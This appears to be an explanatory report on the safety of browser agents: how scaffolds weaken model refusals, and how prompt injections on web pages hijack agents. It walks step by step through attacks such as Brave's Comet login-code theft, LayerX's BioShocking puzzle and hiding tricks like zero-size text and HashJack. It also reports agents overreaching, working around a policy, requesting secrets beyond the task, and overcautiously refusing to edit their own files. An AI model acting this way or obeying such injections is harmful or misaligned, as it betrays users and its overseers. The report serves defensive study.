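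*The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three web agents on WebArena with and without tools and found that tools generally increased the average number of tokens used. The increase was largest for an agent with a very large tool library, because the model had to search the tool descriptions before it could act. Another agent, SkillWeaver, used tools written by a language model. Many were too complicated or too specific to reuse, although they saved steps on some tasks. The third agent, WALT, offered only a few fairly simple tools per site, which were easier for the model to compare with ordinary clicks.

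## Does a scaffold change how safely a model behaves?

A scaffold can make a model more willing to carry out a harmful request. In 2024 the effect was very large for some leading models. It is still large for many open models. It is probably smaller for the strongest commercial models, but published tests of those models rarely compare like with like.

AI companies train their models to refuse help with fraud, weapons, harassment and similar harms, mostly using text conversations. A browser agent gets similar requests along with tool descriptions, page text and a record of its earlier actions. The results below involve only the user and the agent, with no outsider hiding instructions in a web page. Either the agent complies with a harmful request, or it goes further than it should on a harmless one.

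### Models that refused in chat and complied in a browser

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents. In 47 of them, the agent has to write something harmful and usually send or post it. In the other 53, the harm comes from what the agent does on a site, such as trying to guess a password or repeatedly clicking an advertisement to defraud the advertiser. Most tasks ran on imitation websites so that no email or post reached a real person.

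Each task also had a chat version. For example, a chat user might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser version names a recipient and the agent can send the email itself. With no tricks in the wording, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent in OpenHands. GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67% as an agent, and agents built on the other six models attempted between 10% and 25%. The widely quoted GPT-4o result is therefore the highest of the eight. Refusal rates fell least from chat to browser for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1.

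More agents complied when people reworded the requests. With these rewrites, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, the o1-preview agent 63 and the Claude 3 Opus agent 40.

These figures count attempts, whether or not the agent succeeded. GPT-4o did most of the grading and made some errors in both directions, and the browser requests contained details that the chat requests lacked. These limitations fall far short of explaining a rise of 62 points.

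Kumar and colleagues also tried to find the cause. They gave the models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, and the models refused about as often as in plain chat. They then put about 25,000 tokens of a Wikipedia page in front of each chat request, which made a difference only for Gemini 1.5. They suspected that refusal training had included too few long, agent-like inputs.

Their transcripts suggest that the agent loop also contributes. In some runs, the loop kept calling the model after it refused, and the model wrote "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" several times in a row before clicking the button anyway. If a model independently refused 80% of the time at each step, it would refuse ten times in a row in only 11% of runs ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$). Real refusals are not independent, but a scaffold that ends the run at the first refusal gives the model fewer chances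 to change its answer.

### Adding the scaffold one part at a time

Chiang and colleagues tried to find which parts of the scaffold were responsible. They also used GPT-4o and OpenHands, and borrowed imitation websites from BrowserART. They wrote ten harmful requests and ran each three times, adding one part of the scaffold after another. People did most of the grading, using three categories: a clear refusal, which stops the run; a refusal followed by action; and no refusal.

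| Set-up | Clear refusal | Refused but acted | No refusal | Completed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | Could not act |
| Goal added to the system prompt | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% | Could not act |
| Actions chosen step by step | 73.3% | 0% | 26.7% | Could not act |
| Event stream added (the full agent) | 53.3% | 0% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Full agent on real websites | 10.0% | 23.3% | 66.7% | 3.3% |

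In the second row, the request appears in both the system prompt and the user's message. In the third, the model also receives a list of actions and chooses from it one action at a time. Clear refusals fell less, to 83.3%, when the model had to plan the whole sequence in advance. The event stream is the interaction history.

The effects of the parts also depended on one another. A list of actions had no effect when the goal was not in the system prompt. When Chiang and colleagues turned off OpenHands' rewording of the user's goal, clear refusals by the full agent rose from 53.3% to 66.7%. Rewording a goal to clarify it can also make a harmful goal sound milder.

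An agent that does not refuse a harmful request may still fail to carry it out. The full agent did not refuse in 14 of 30 runs, but it completed the harmful task in only 10. In the other four, it went along with the request but did not produce a workable plan.

On real websites, clear refusals fell to 3 of 30, yet the agent completed only one harmful task. Real pages are longer and more complicated than the imitations, which may have made the harm harder to recognise and certainly made the tasks harder to finish. GPT-4o's poor navigation of real pages was the main protection for the users' intended victims. Agents navigate much better now, so that protection has probably weakened.

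Thirty runs is a small sample. If the runs were independent, 14 failures to refuse would give a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 64% for the failure rate. But three runs of the same request are likely to turn out alike. In the worst case, where the repeats add no information, the sample is effectively ten requests and the interval widens to about 21% to 74%. The fall from 30 clear refusals to 16 is still probably real, especially as Kumar and colleagues found a large drop with the same model and platform.

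The contribution of each part is much less certain. The first drop, from 100% to 93.3%, is a difference of two runs, which could both come from one request. Adding the event stream removed six clear refusals, but a standard test gives p ≈ 0.11 even assuming the runs are independent. The order of the additions may also matter, since each part was measured with the earlier parts already in place.

### Tool descriptions and page text in newer models

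*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment of the same kind on eight open-weight models, whose internal computations anyone can inspect. The harmful requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each request with tools that could carry it out. The table gives the refusal rates for five of the models.

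| Model | Plain chat | System prompt for an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in text | Told to call the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling the models that they were agents made little difference to refusals. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even with an instruction to reply in ordinary text, and telling them to make the tool call lowered refusals further. The total fall ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 points. The chat and agent results in the table were not measured in quite the same way, because a classifier judged the chat answers while a program searched the agent's output for calls to the relevant tools.

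The results conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, who found models about as safe with dummy tools as without them. They tested mostly large commercial models, whose makers may have covered tool calls in safety training. The two groups also used different requests and tools, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

One explanation concerns the format of the tool descriptions. Scaffolds usually supply these as JSON, a structured format with nested fields for names, types and required values. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To locate the cause, they measured a signal inside the model. They averaged its internal state over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction" $r$. The refusal score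 of a new request with internal state $h$ is then

$$s = \frac{h^\top r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

A useful score should be higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. With chat inputs, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 92.7% of the time (chance would be 50%). A role description barely changed this figure, instructions on using tools lowered it to 89.1%, and adding the tool descriptions lowered it to 74.0%.

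Pan and colleagues then rewrote the descriptions as plain text with the same content, and the figure recovered to 88.5%. When they kept the JSON but replaced its meaningful words with nonsense, the figure rose only to 77.6%. The format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do, perhaps because models learn in training to expect a tool call after descriptions in that format. Two other small models gave similar results.

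Pan and colleagues propose a defence, SafeKeep, that makes use of this. The scaffold first shows the model the request with plain-text tool descriptions and asks whether the request is safe. It supplies the JSON descriptions and lets the agent act only if the request passes. The average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models, including some whose internals the researchers could not see. A similar check that kept the JSON format was less effective.

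Web pages can also weaken refusals, and the effect seems to depend mainly on the page's subject. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with a refusal. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell from 83.4% without a page to 18.1% with a page on the subject of the harmful request, but only to 77.0% with an unrelated page of the same length. For the larger 14B model, it fell from 92.1% to 30.3% with a related page and to 79.0% with an unrelated one. The tests used 50 requests per model for which a page was already known to break refusal, so they help explain the effect but do not measure how common it is.

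This may be why the Wikipedia page had so little effect in BrowserART. It was long but unrelated to the requests, whereas a browser agent that accepts a harmful task looks for pages relevant to it.

### System prompts can move behaviour in either direction

The system prompt is one of the easiest parts of a scaffold to change, because the agent's developer writes it. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested how much it affects the behaviour of six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had tools for working with sensitive records in fields such as finance and education. In each field, five of the seven harmful scenarios used jailbreaks, which are wording designed to get around refusal training. One version of the system prompt added a paragraph telling the model to check that an action was authorised, and another told it to call tools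 proactively.

GPT-5.2 avoided all forbidden tool calls in 31% of runs with the neutral prompt, 73% with the cautious one and 16% with the one that encouraged tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate varied less, from 74% to 95%. Much of Claude's lead came from not using tools at all, which it did in 74% of its runs with the neutral prompt. In runs where a model made at least one call, all six were similarly unsafe, avoiding forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

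A model could refuse a request in writing and still make the forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals accompanied a forbidden call. The scoring was strict, since in most fields any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, even if the model later declined to pass the data on. The study had no chat-only condition, so it measures disagreement between a model's words and its actions, not whether the model became less safe when moved from chat to agent.

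When Cartagena and Teixeira had the software block forbidden calls, the models kept attempting them at about the same rate, but less personal information appeared in their answers. In one run, Claude recognised a jailbreak in its written reasoning, then requested four production passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether to allow it. The software blocked the request, but a scaffold without such controls would have returned the passwords and keys.

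Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, did include matched chat requests. They tested five open models in a minimal scaffold without memory or planning, and counted only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. When tools were available, 10% to 52% of these led to an unsafe call. A cautious system prompt reduced the figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B. Command R 7B had the lowest overall rate, but it made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

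Cautious prompts can also stop an agent from doing harmless work. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents attempt machine-learning research, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes treated its own workspace files as untrusted code that needed a malware check, and refused to edit them. The researchers added a paragraph to the prompt telling the agent that the files were its own and that it should ignore internal system reminders to the contrary.

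### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap is still wide among open models, but its size varies greatly. In tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, Gemma 4 12B, from 2026, lost 15.5 points, while Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, lost 84.4. Age does not explain all of this variation, since the larger Llama 3.1 70B lost only 28.5 points and the newer Qwen3 32B lost 67.3.

Agents for phones and desktops appear less safe. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested phone agents on harmful tasks, and four open models, including AutoGLM-Phone and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, never refused one. Most of the commercial agents reacted mainly to openly malicious requests, such as threats, and seldom to tasks that hid their purpose behind an ordinary action.

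*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested computer-use agents on harmless-sounding instructions with harmful results. Claude models refused a fair number of these tasks when run directly, but agent frameworks attempted about 95% or more, however well the underlying model had learned to refuse. The measure is harsh because it counts a task as attempted if the agent proceeds in any of three runs. The results still suggest that a scaffold can cancel much of a model's caution.

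For the leading commercial models, the best evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a community article on the Claude Opus 4.6 card, reports how often models refused malicious computer-use tasks without extra safeguards. Opus 4.6 refused 88.3%, Opus 4.5 88.4%, Sonnet 4.5 86.1% and the small Haiku 4.5 77.7%. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on that model's card, reports that Opus 4.5 behaved correctly on 99.78% of harmful chat requests. The two tests contain different requests, so the 11-point difference for Opus 4.5 is only weak evidence of a remaining gap between chat and computer use.

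Anthropic's explanation supports that hint. In The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, the company reports seeing some kinds of misuse when Opus 4.6 operated programs on a screen, but rarely or never in text. It concluded that its standard training was "likely less effective in GUI settings" (graphical interfaces). Opus 4.5 gave similar results in the same environment.

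Later cards report progress but give few figures for comparison. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card puts Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use. Anthropic also reports that the system prompt of its claude.ai chat service improved how Opus 5, released in July, handled harmful requests, which is evidence that a scaffold can make a model safer as well as less safe.

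An agent that refuses 88% of malicious tasks is clearly safer than one that attempts 74% of them, so the gap has probably narrowed for openly malicious requests to the best commercial models. However, part of that contrast reflects differences between companies. The Claude 3 Opus agent attempted only 11% of BrowserART in 2024, close to the 12% of malicious tasks that Opus 4.6 failed to refuse on a different test. None of these sources tests a current commercial model on the same requests in both chat and a browser, which would be needed to settle the matter.

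### When agents do more than the user asked

An agent overreaches when it takes steps that the user did not ask for and would probably not have approved. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though not one serious enough to affect the decision to release the model. The examples in *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* include collecting login tokens for service accounts, deleting files and sending unauthorised emails to get past an obstacle. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach the systems of real organisations.

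These reports show that overreach occurs, but not how much the scaffold contributes. The clearest evidence of its contribution is a control test by Cartagena and Teixeira in which users made only legitimate requests. The models made forbidden calls in 1.8% of runs with the neutral system prompt and in 7.7% with the one that encouraged tool use. In one run, the user asked only for a system's logging level. DeepSeek V3.2 looked it up and then requested the entire configuration, which contained secrets. DeepSeek made 92 of the 147 forbidden calls, and Claude made none in 648 runs. Cartagena and Teixeira treat these calls as false alarms by their scoring rules, and some may be, but in the example above DeepSeek clearly requested more than the task required.

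A model can also overreach by finding a way around a rule. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a customer-service test in which the model was supposed to refuse a change. Opus 4.5 instead found a series of permitted steps that gave the customer the same result. Anthropic described this as creative problem solving, though a company that had written the policy to prevent such changes might disagree. In this case, a clearer instruction in the scaffold was enough to stop the behaviour, which disappeared when the policy stated that it was meant to block every route to the change.

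Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. *AgentHazard* (2026) argues that harm can build up over steps that each look acceptable, which a test of single requests would miss. But more steps can also reveal a task's real purpose. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, the phone agents refused markedly more often over the whole task than at its first step. None of this isolates the effect of length, because longer tasks usually differ in other ways too.

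Sometimes the user's request is harmless and only the screen shows that carrying it out would do damage. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on such tasks, each paired with a harmless version, and found that they often took the harmful action. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, the general-purpose models took the harmful action in only 1.1% to 22.0% of cases. These models could recognise the danger, but were much more likely to avoid it when the user described it than when it appeared only on the screen. The added sentence had little effect on two models built for computer use, which took the harmful action in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases.

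Commercial models carried out the harmful version far less often, but for three of the five this was partly because they did less of everything. Those three completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions, compared with at least 91.8% for the better-performing models in the test. An agent that does nothing would have a perfect safety score, so a low rate of harm has to be considered alongside the share of ordinary work the agent finishes.

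## How does text on a web page become a command to the agent?

A sentence on a web page can act as a command because the scaffold puts it into the same input as the user's request, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between the two. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next, so a sentence addressed to the agent can influence that prediction whether the user typed it or a stranger posted it in a comment.

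Scaffolds label the parts of the input, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the model processes the labels the same way as the rest of the input, and the training only makes it less likely to follow instructions on the page. Some scaffolds also make the labels less distinct. OpenHands, for example, puts the page into the user prompt.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full statement of the problem. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, usually someone trying to make a chatbot break its rules. Greshake's group pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or emails, an attacker can influence another person's model without access to it. One of their targets was Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and had a sidebar in Microsoft Edge that could read the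 open page. Instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

They compared reading untrusted text to running untrusted code, except that the attacker may not have to write a program. In their tests, the attacker could sometimes just describe a goal and leave the model to work out the steps. An attacker could also use a short injection to have the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. In an email assistant, an injected message could cause the assistant to send copies of that message to other people, much as a computer worm spreads.

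### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem before. Many websites build database commands, written in the language SQL, by inserting text that a visitor has typed. A ticket site might look up a station like this:

```
SELECT * FROM trains WHERE station = 'York'
```

If the visitor types "King's Cross", the apostrophe ends the quoted text early, and the database tries to read the rest of the name as part of the command. Here the result is only an error. An attacker, however, can choose the rest so that it forms a working command, perhaps one that copies or changes the whole database. This is SQL injection, and the remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the station separately:

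```
SELECT * FROM trains WHERE station = ?
```

The database treats whatever arrives for the placeholder as a value, so no station name can change what the command does.

David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. A database handles commands and values differently, while a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to put instructions ahead of data, or mark which passages are data, but all of these add a distinction that the model does not make by itself. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Gavish (2026) likewise says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect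 prompt injections* that developers cannot solve the problem once and move on.

Even if the model always knew who had written each sentence, a browser agent would still have to follow some of the page's instructions, whereas a database never has to treat a station name as a command. A ticket site may tell visitors to enter the day before the month, or to choose a seat before paying, and an agent that ignored this could not finish the booking. These ordinary instructions also make attacks hard to spot. In *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged roughly 19% to 28% of harmless pages when asked to detect injections.

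It is often unclear who wrote the text on a web page. Most pages include advertisements, widgets and scripts from other companies, and those scripts can write directly into the page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) traced each element on 1,270 real web pages to the script that had created or changed it. The browser's standard records wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself, so a scaffold that relied on those records to separate trusted from untrusted text would make many mistakes. Many scaffolds don't tell the model where text came from, so an advertisement and the site's own checkout button reach it as the same kind of text.

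David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Browsers guard against this by using an element's type and source to decide what it can do. Ordinary text cannot submit a form or send a request, so a website can safely publish comments after removing any scripts. Iqbal explains that this filter does not stop a prompt injection, which consists only of words. An agent that reads those words may submit a form itself, using its user's accounts.

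### From a Reddit comment to a stolen login code

Chaikin and Sahib published a complete example in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025. Both worked at Brave, a browser company that was developing its own agent and had been examining competitors' products. They demonstrated how an attacker could use Perplexity's Comet browser to take over a user's Perplexity account. The attacker needed the user's email address and the one-time code that Perplexity emails at login.

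The attack started with a Reddit comment that hid instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader chooses to see it. The user opened the page and clicked Comet's summary button, and the agent did the rest without further input. The table matches each step with the scaffold decision that made it possible, as far as it can be inferred from Comet's behaviour and the fixes Chaikin and Sahib proposed.

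| What happened | Scaffold decision that allowed it |
|---|---|
| The model received the hidden comment along with the rest of the page | Comet sent page text to the model without separating it from the user's request |
| The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address | The model could still navigate to other pages when the user had asked only for a summary |
| The agent opened a Perplexity login page and requested a code | Comet did not stop actions that had nothing to do with the request |
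| The agent opened Gmail and read the code | The agent worked in the user's own browser session, which was signed in to Gmail |
| The agent posted the address and the code in a reply to the comment | Comet let the agent publish text without asking the user |

The user was already signed in to Perplexity, so the site would not normally have sent a new code at the third step. To get around this, the instructions gave the site's address with an extra full stop after "ai". This address leads to the same site, but the browser treats it as a different domain, so the existing login did not apply. The same-origin policy did not prevent any of this, because the agent opened each page as the user would have.

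A different decision at almost any of these points would have stopped the attack. An agent that could only summarise pages could not have left Reddit, even if the comment had completely deceived the model. Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers keep page content separate from the user's instructions, check each proposed action against the user's request, and ask the user to confirm sensitive steps, such as sending an email. They also recommended separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing so that users could not start it by accident.

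Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the patch now worked. After publishing, Chaikin and Sahib added that further tests had shown Comet was still partly vulnerable. Brave competes with Perplexity, and its demonstration does not show how often the attack succeeds, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a short account of Brave's research, describes several later disclosures about other AI browsers.

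### A game that changed what the agents would do

Hidden text drew the agent away from the user's task in the Comet attack, but in an attack called BioShocking the harmful step was part of the task. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 24 June that the security company LayerX had tested BioShocking on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

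LayerX built a web page with a puzzle and asked six agents to solve it. The page first asked for the sum of two and two and accepted only five. Once an agent had worked out that the puzzle rewarded wrong answers, the page directed it to another address to copy the contents of a text box. That address redirected to a private GitHub repository where the user was signed in, and the text there was login credentials. All six agents copied the credentials and handed them over to finish the puzzle, and none treated this as a breach of its safety rules.

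LayerX attributes the result to the fictional frame. In its view, an agent follows its safety rules because it treats its surroundings as real, and once it accepts that two plus two makes five, it applies the game's rules to whatever comes next. People have used a similar trick on chatbots since soon after ChatGPT's release, by inventing a scenario in which the model has no restrictions.

The explanation is plausible, but the demonstration cannot confirm it. LayerX describes no control run in which the agents encountered the same redirect without the strange arithmetic. The redirect may have mattered as much as the fiction, because it hid where the agents were going. The agents had also been told to win, and copying the text looked like the next move.

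Whatever the cause, the case shows the limits of telling an agent to ignore instructions on web pages. Playing an online game requires following the page's instructions, so the user's request gave the attacker some authority over the agent. The scaffold could instead have detected that a puzzle had led to a different site where the user was signed in, and asked the user before reading anything there. LayerX recommends this kind of confirmation.

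The products had changed by the time the story appeared. LayerX sent its reports to five of the vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's patch failed, and the other three companies never replied. Mascellino asked the vendors for comment but reported no responses. The credentials were in a harmless test file, and six successes in six products are little evidence of how often the attack would work in ordinary use.

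### What each page format can hide

An attacker who hides instructions from people must still put them where the scaffold will pick them up, and the observation format determines where that is. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an unusually thorough attempt. A scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 injections aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. The attacker had labelled the hiding methods in the page's code, and used so many that the attack could succeed if only one worked.

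Some of the 24 had a font size of zero, and others were placed thousands of pixels beyond the edge of the screen. A scaffold that passes on the page code will include all of this text. The accessibility tree leaves out elements that the page has set not to display, but it normally keeps off-screen text. Legitimate websites also use off-screen text to give blind visitors extra explanations, so a scaffold can't discard everything a sighted person wouldn't see.

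Scripts created other injections in the advertisement while the page was running. One script stored the instructions in encoded form, waited, then decoded them and added them to the page. A security scanner that checked only the HTML sent by the site would find no readable instructions, but a browser agent that read the live page would receive the decoded text. Another script drew the instructions as an image, so they were missing from the page's text, but a model that reads images could still see them in a screenshot.

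In 2023, Greshake and colleagues built an example of instructions hidden in an image. Brave later found that screenshots in Comet and other AI browsers could carry text that people could not see. Switching from page code to screenshots therefore removes some ways to hide instructions but adds others.

An injection can also be in the page's address. The part of an address after a # sign, called the fragment, usually tells the browser which part of the page to show. In a technique known as HashJack, which Unit 42 includes in its list of delivery methods, an attacker adds instructions to the fragment of a link to a reputable site. The browser does not send the fragment to the website, so the site's owner cannot filter out the instructions. The attack depends on the scaffold giving the model the full address, so a scaffold that cut off the fragment would prevent it.

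An attacker can rely on a site's reputation when posting instructions in a comment or review, and so does not need technical tricks to hide them. A scaffold that trusted all of Reddit would have trusted the comment in the Comet demonstration. Job advertisements and marketplace listings create the same problem, because the company that runs the site did not write them.

The format in which a model receives a page also affects how likely it is to obey the page's text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages in four formats. Smaller models followed the injected instruction in up to 8% of trials with plain text, while compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1% with formats that preserved the page's structure. Tags can show that a sentence comes from a comment or a metadata field, so a scaffold that strips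 them to save tokens also removes that evidence.

Converting a page can also remove or alter the attack. Chen and colleagues converted each page in their collection into HTML, Markdown (a simple text format), an accessibility tree and a screenshot. They kept a page only if the injection appeared in all four formats and a clean copy of the page looked harmless in all four. About 30% of the pages from live websites failed this test, even though the researchers could try up to three placements for each injection. So if a product appears to resist an attack in one format, the conversion may have removed the attack.

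### Attacks found on live websites

Injections are easy to find on the public web, but most are not attempts to steal from anyone. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches by hand, some of them in groups, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Four fifths came from the site's own operator. Many of these operators wanted to stop AI companies from reusing their content or to expose bots posing as people.

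Two other search services brought the total to about 15,400. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, was a request for random numbers only. Only 13 injections were attempts to extract secrets or a system prompt. About half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page. A browser agent working from page code, an accessibility tree or a screenshot would not normally receive these headers. The main targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk.

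Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and pages designed to keep AI systems away. One of those pages lured them to a second page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude and often looked like experiments. The number of malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not say how many there were, so the increase could be small in absolute terms.

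Both searches could miss attacks with unusual wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, where a comment like the one in Brave's demonstration would appear.

Security companies have reported more alarming aims. In March 2026, Unit 42 described twelve live cases, including instructions to send $5,000 to an attacker's account, buy running shoes and delete a database. It rated severity by what the attacker wanted, so a crude request with little chance of success could still be rated critical. In its data, 37.8% of the injections were in plain view rather than hidden. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more cases, including attempts to commit fraud or steal the keys that give programs access to online services.

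Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools.

The latest evidence is also the most relevant to browser agents, because it comes from pages that a deployed agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at Perplexity, studied about 1.09 million distinct pages that automatic filters had flagged as possible attacks. Three AI models each voted twice on whether a page was an attack, and 58,036 pages received at least four of the six votes. Agents therefore encounter injections during real work. The figures do not give a rate, which would require the total number of pages visited, and models rather than people made the selection.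 When the researchers replayed the attacks unchanged, the attacks succeeded on only a few percent of tasks.

Confirmed harm is much harder to find than attempts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of an injection fooling an advertisement checker in actual use. Iqbal writes that such attacks already occur in practice, and mentions hidden Reddit text that made an agent leak a login code. That example is Brave's demonstration on a real product, and it had no actual victim.

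The shortage of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a search of web pages cannot show whether any agent obeyed instructions on them. The evidence would be in a vendor's logs or a victim's accounts, and a victim might never connect a theft with a page the agent had summarised. Google suggests that attackers had little reason to invest in these attacks while AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions. It expects attempts to become more numerous and sophisticated as agents become more capable.

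## How often do injection attacks succeed against trained and filtered agents?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that almost no attacks succeeded in its own tests of its browser agent with every safeguard running. In October, researchers let an attacker revise each injection up to 64 times. The attacker succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 without those safeguards, and on 65% against GPT-5.5. Both results can be right, because a success rate depends on how hard the attacker tries, how many attempts the attacker gets, which safeguards are on, and what the tester counts as one attack.

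The defences in these tests depend on a model's judgement. Developers train the agent to ignore instructions in the content it reads. They also add classifiers, separate models that screen pages for injections or check the agent's next action. Both make an attack less likely to work, but neither rules it out.

### Training the agent against an automated attacker

Anthropic trains Claude by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and is rewarded for good results. In November 2025, the company explained that it puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. Old attacks soon stop being useful for this training, so the company keeps a library and adds each new attack that beats a current model. The attacks come from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use.

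OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how a vendor can find new attacks before outsiders do. OpenAI built an attacker from a language model and trained it, also by reinforcement learning, to hijack the Atlas browser agent. The process works like this:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate injection aimed at a harmful result, such as an unwanted email or a bank transfer.
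2. It sends the candidate to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if the agent had come across the injection during a task.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker model uses this record to revise the injection, and goes through the simulator several more times before it settles on a final version.
5. The final version's success or failure becomes the training signal, so the attacker model improves over many rounds.
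6. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the successful attacks, giving priority to those that the current agent fails to resist. Its engineers also use the records to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context.

OpenAI trained its attacker model with reinforcement learning because a realistic attack may take many steps and only succeed or fail at the end. OpenAI says the model could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies human testers had missed. The attacker model has an advantage over outsiders because it can read agent reasoning that OpenAI does not show to users.

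In OpenAI's example, the attacker model plants an email in the user's inbox that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email while doing this, takes it as an instruction, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

By the time of the post, on 22 December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a model trained against attacks of this kind. The post is good evidence that the method finds serious weaknesses, but OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the change, so the post doesn't show how much safer Atlas became.

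### Classifiers for pages and actions

Claude in Chrome uses classifiers at two points. Classifiers that Anthropic calls probes scan the result of each tool call, such as the text of a page or an email. If a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. A second classifier compares Claude's next action with the user's request and blocks it if they don't match. It can catch an attack that the probes missed because it doesn't have to recognise the wording that deceived the model. It has less evidence of an attack when the harmful step looks like part of the task, as in the BioShocking puzzle.

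The main difficulty in screening pages is false alarms. Chen and colleagues built BrowseSafe++, a collection of injections, mostly from pages visited by a deployed agent. It has 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present, so a detector can't score well just by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks. The table shows four of the detectors they tested, with the share of attacks caught calculated from their figures for accuracy and false alarms.

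| Detector | Attacks caught, page code | False alarms, page code | False alarms, Markdown | False alarms, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
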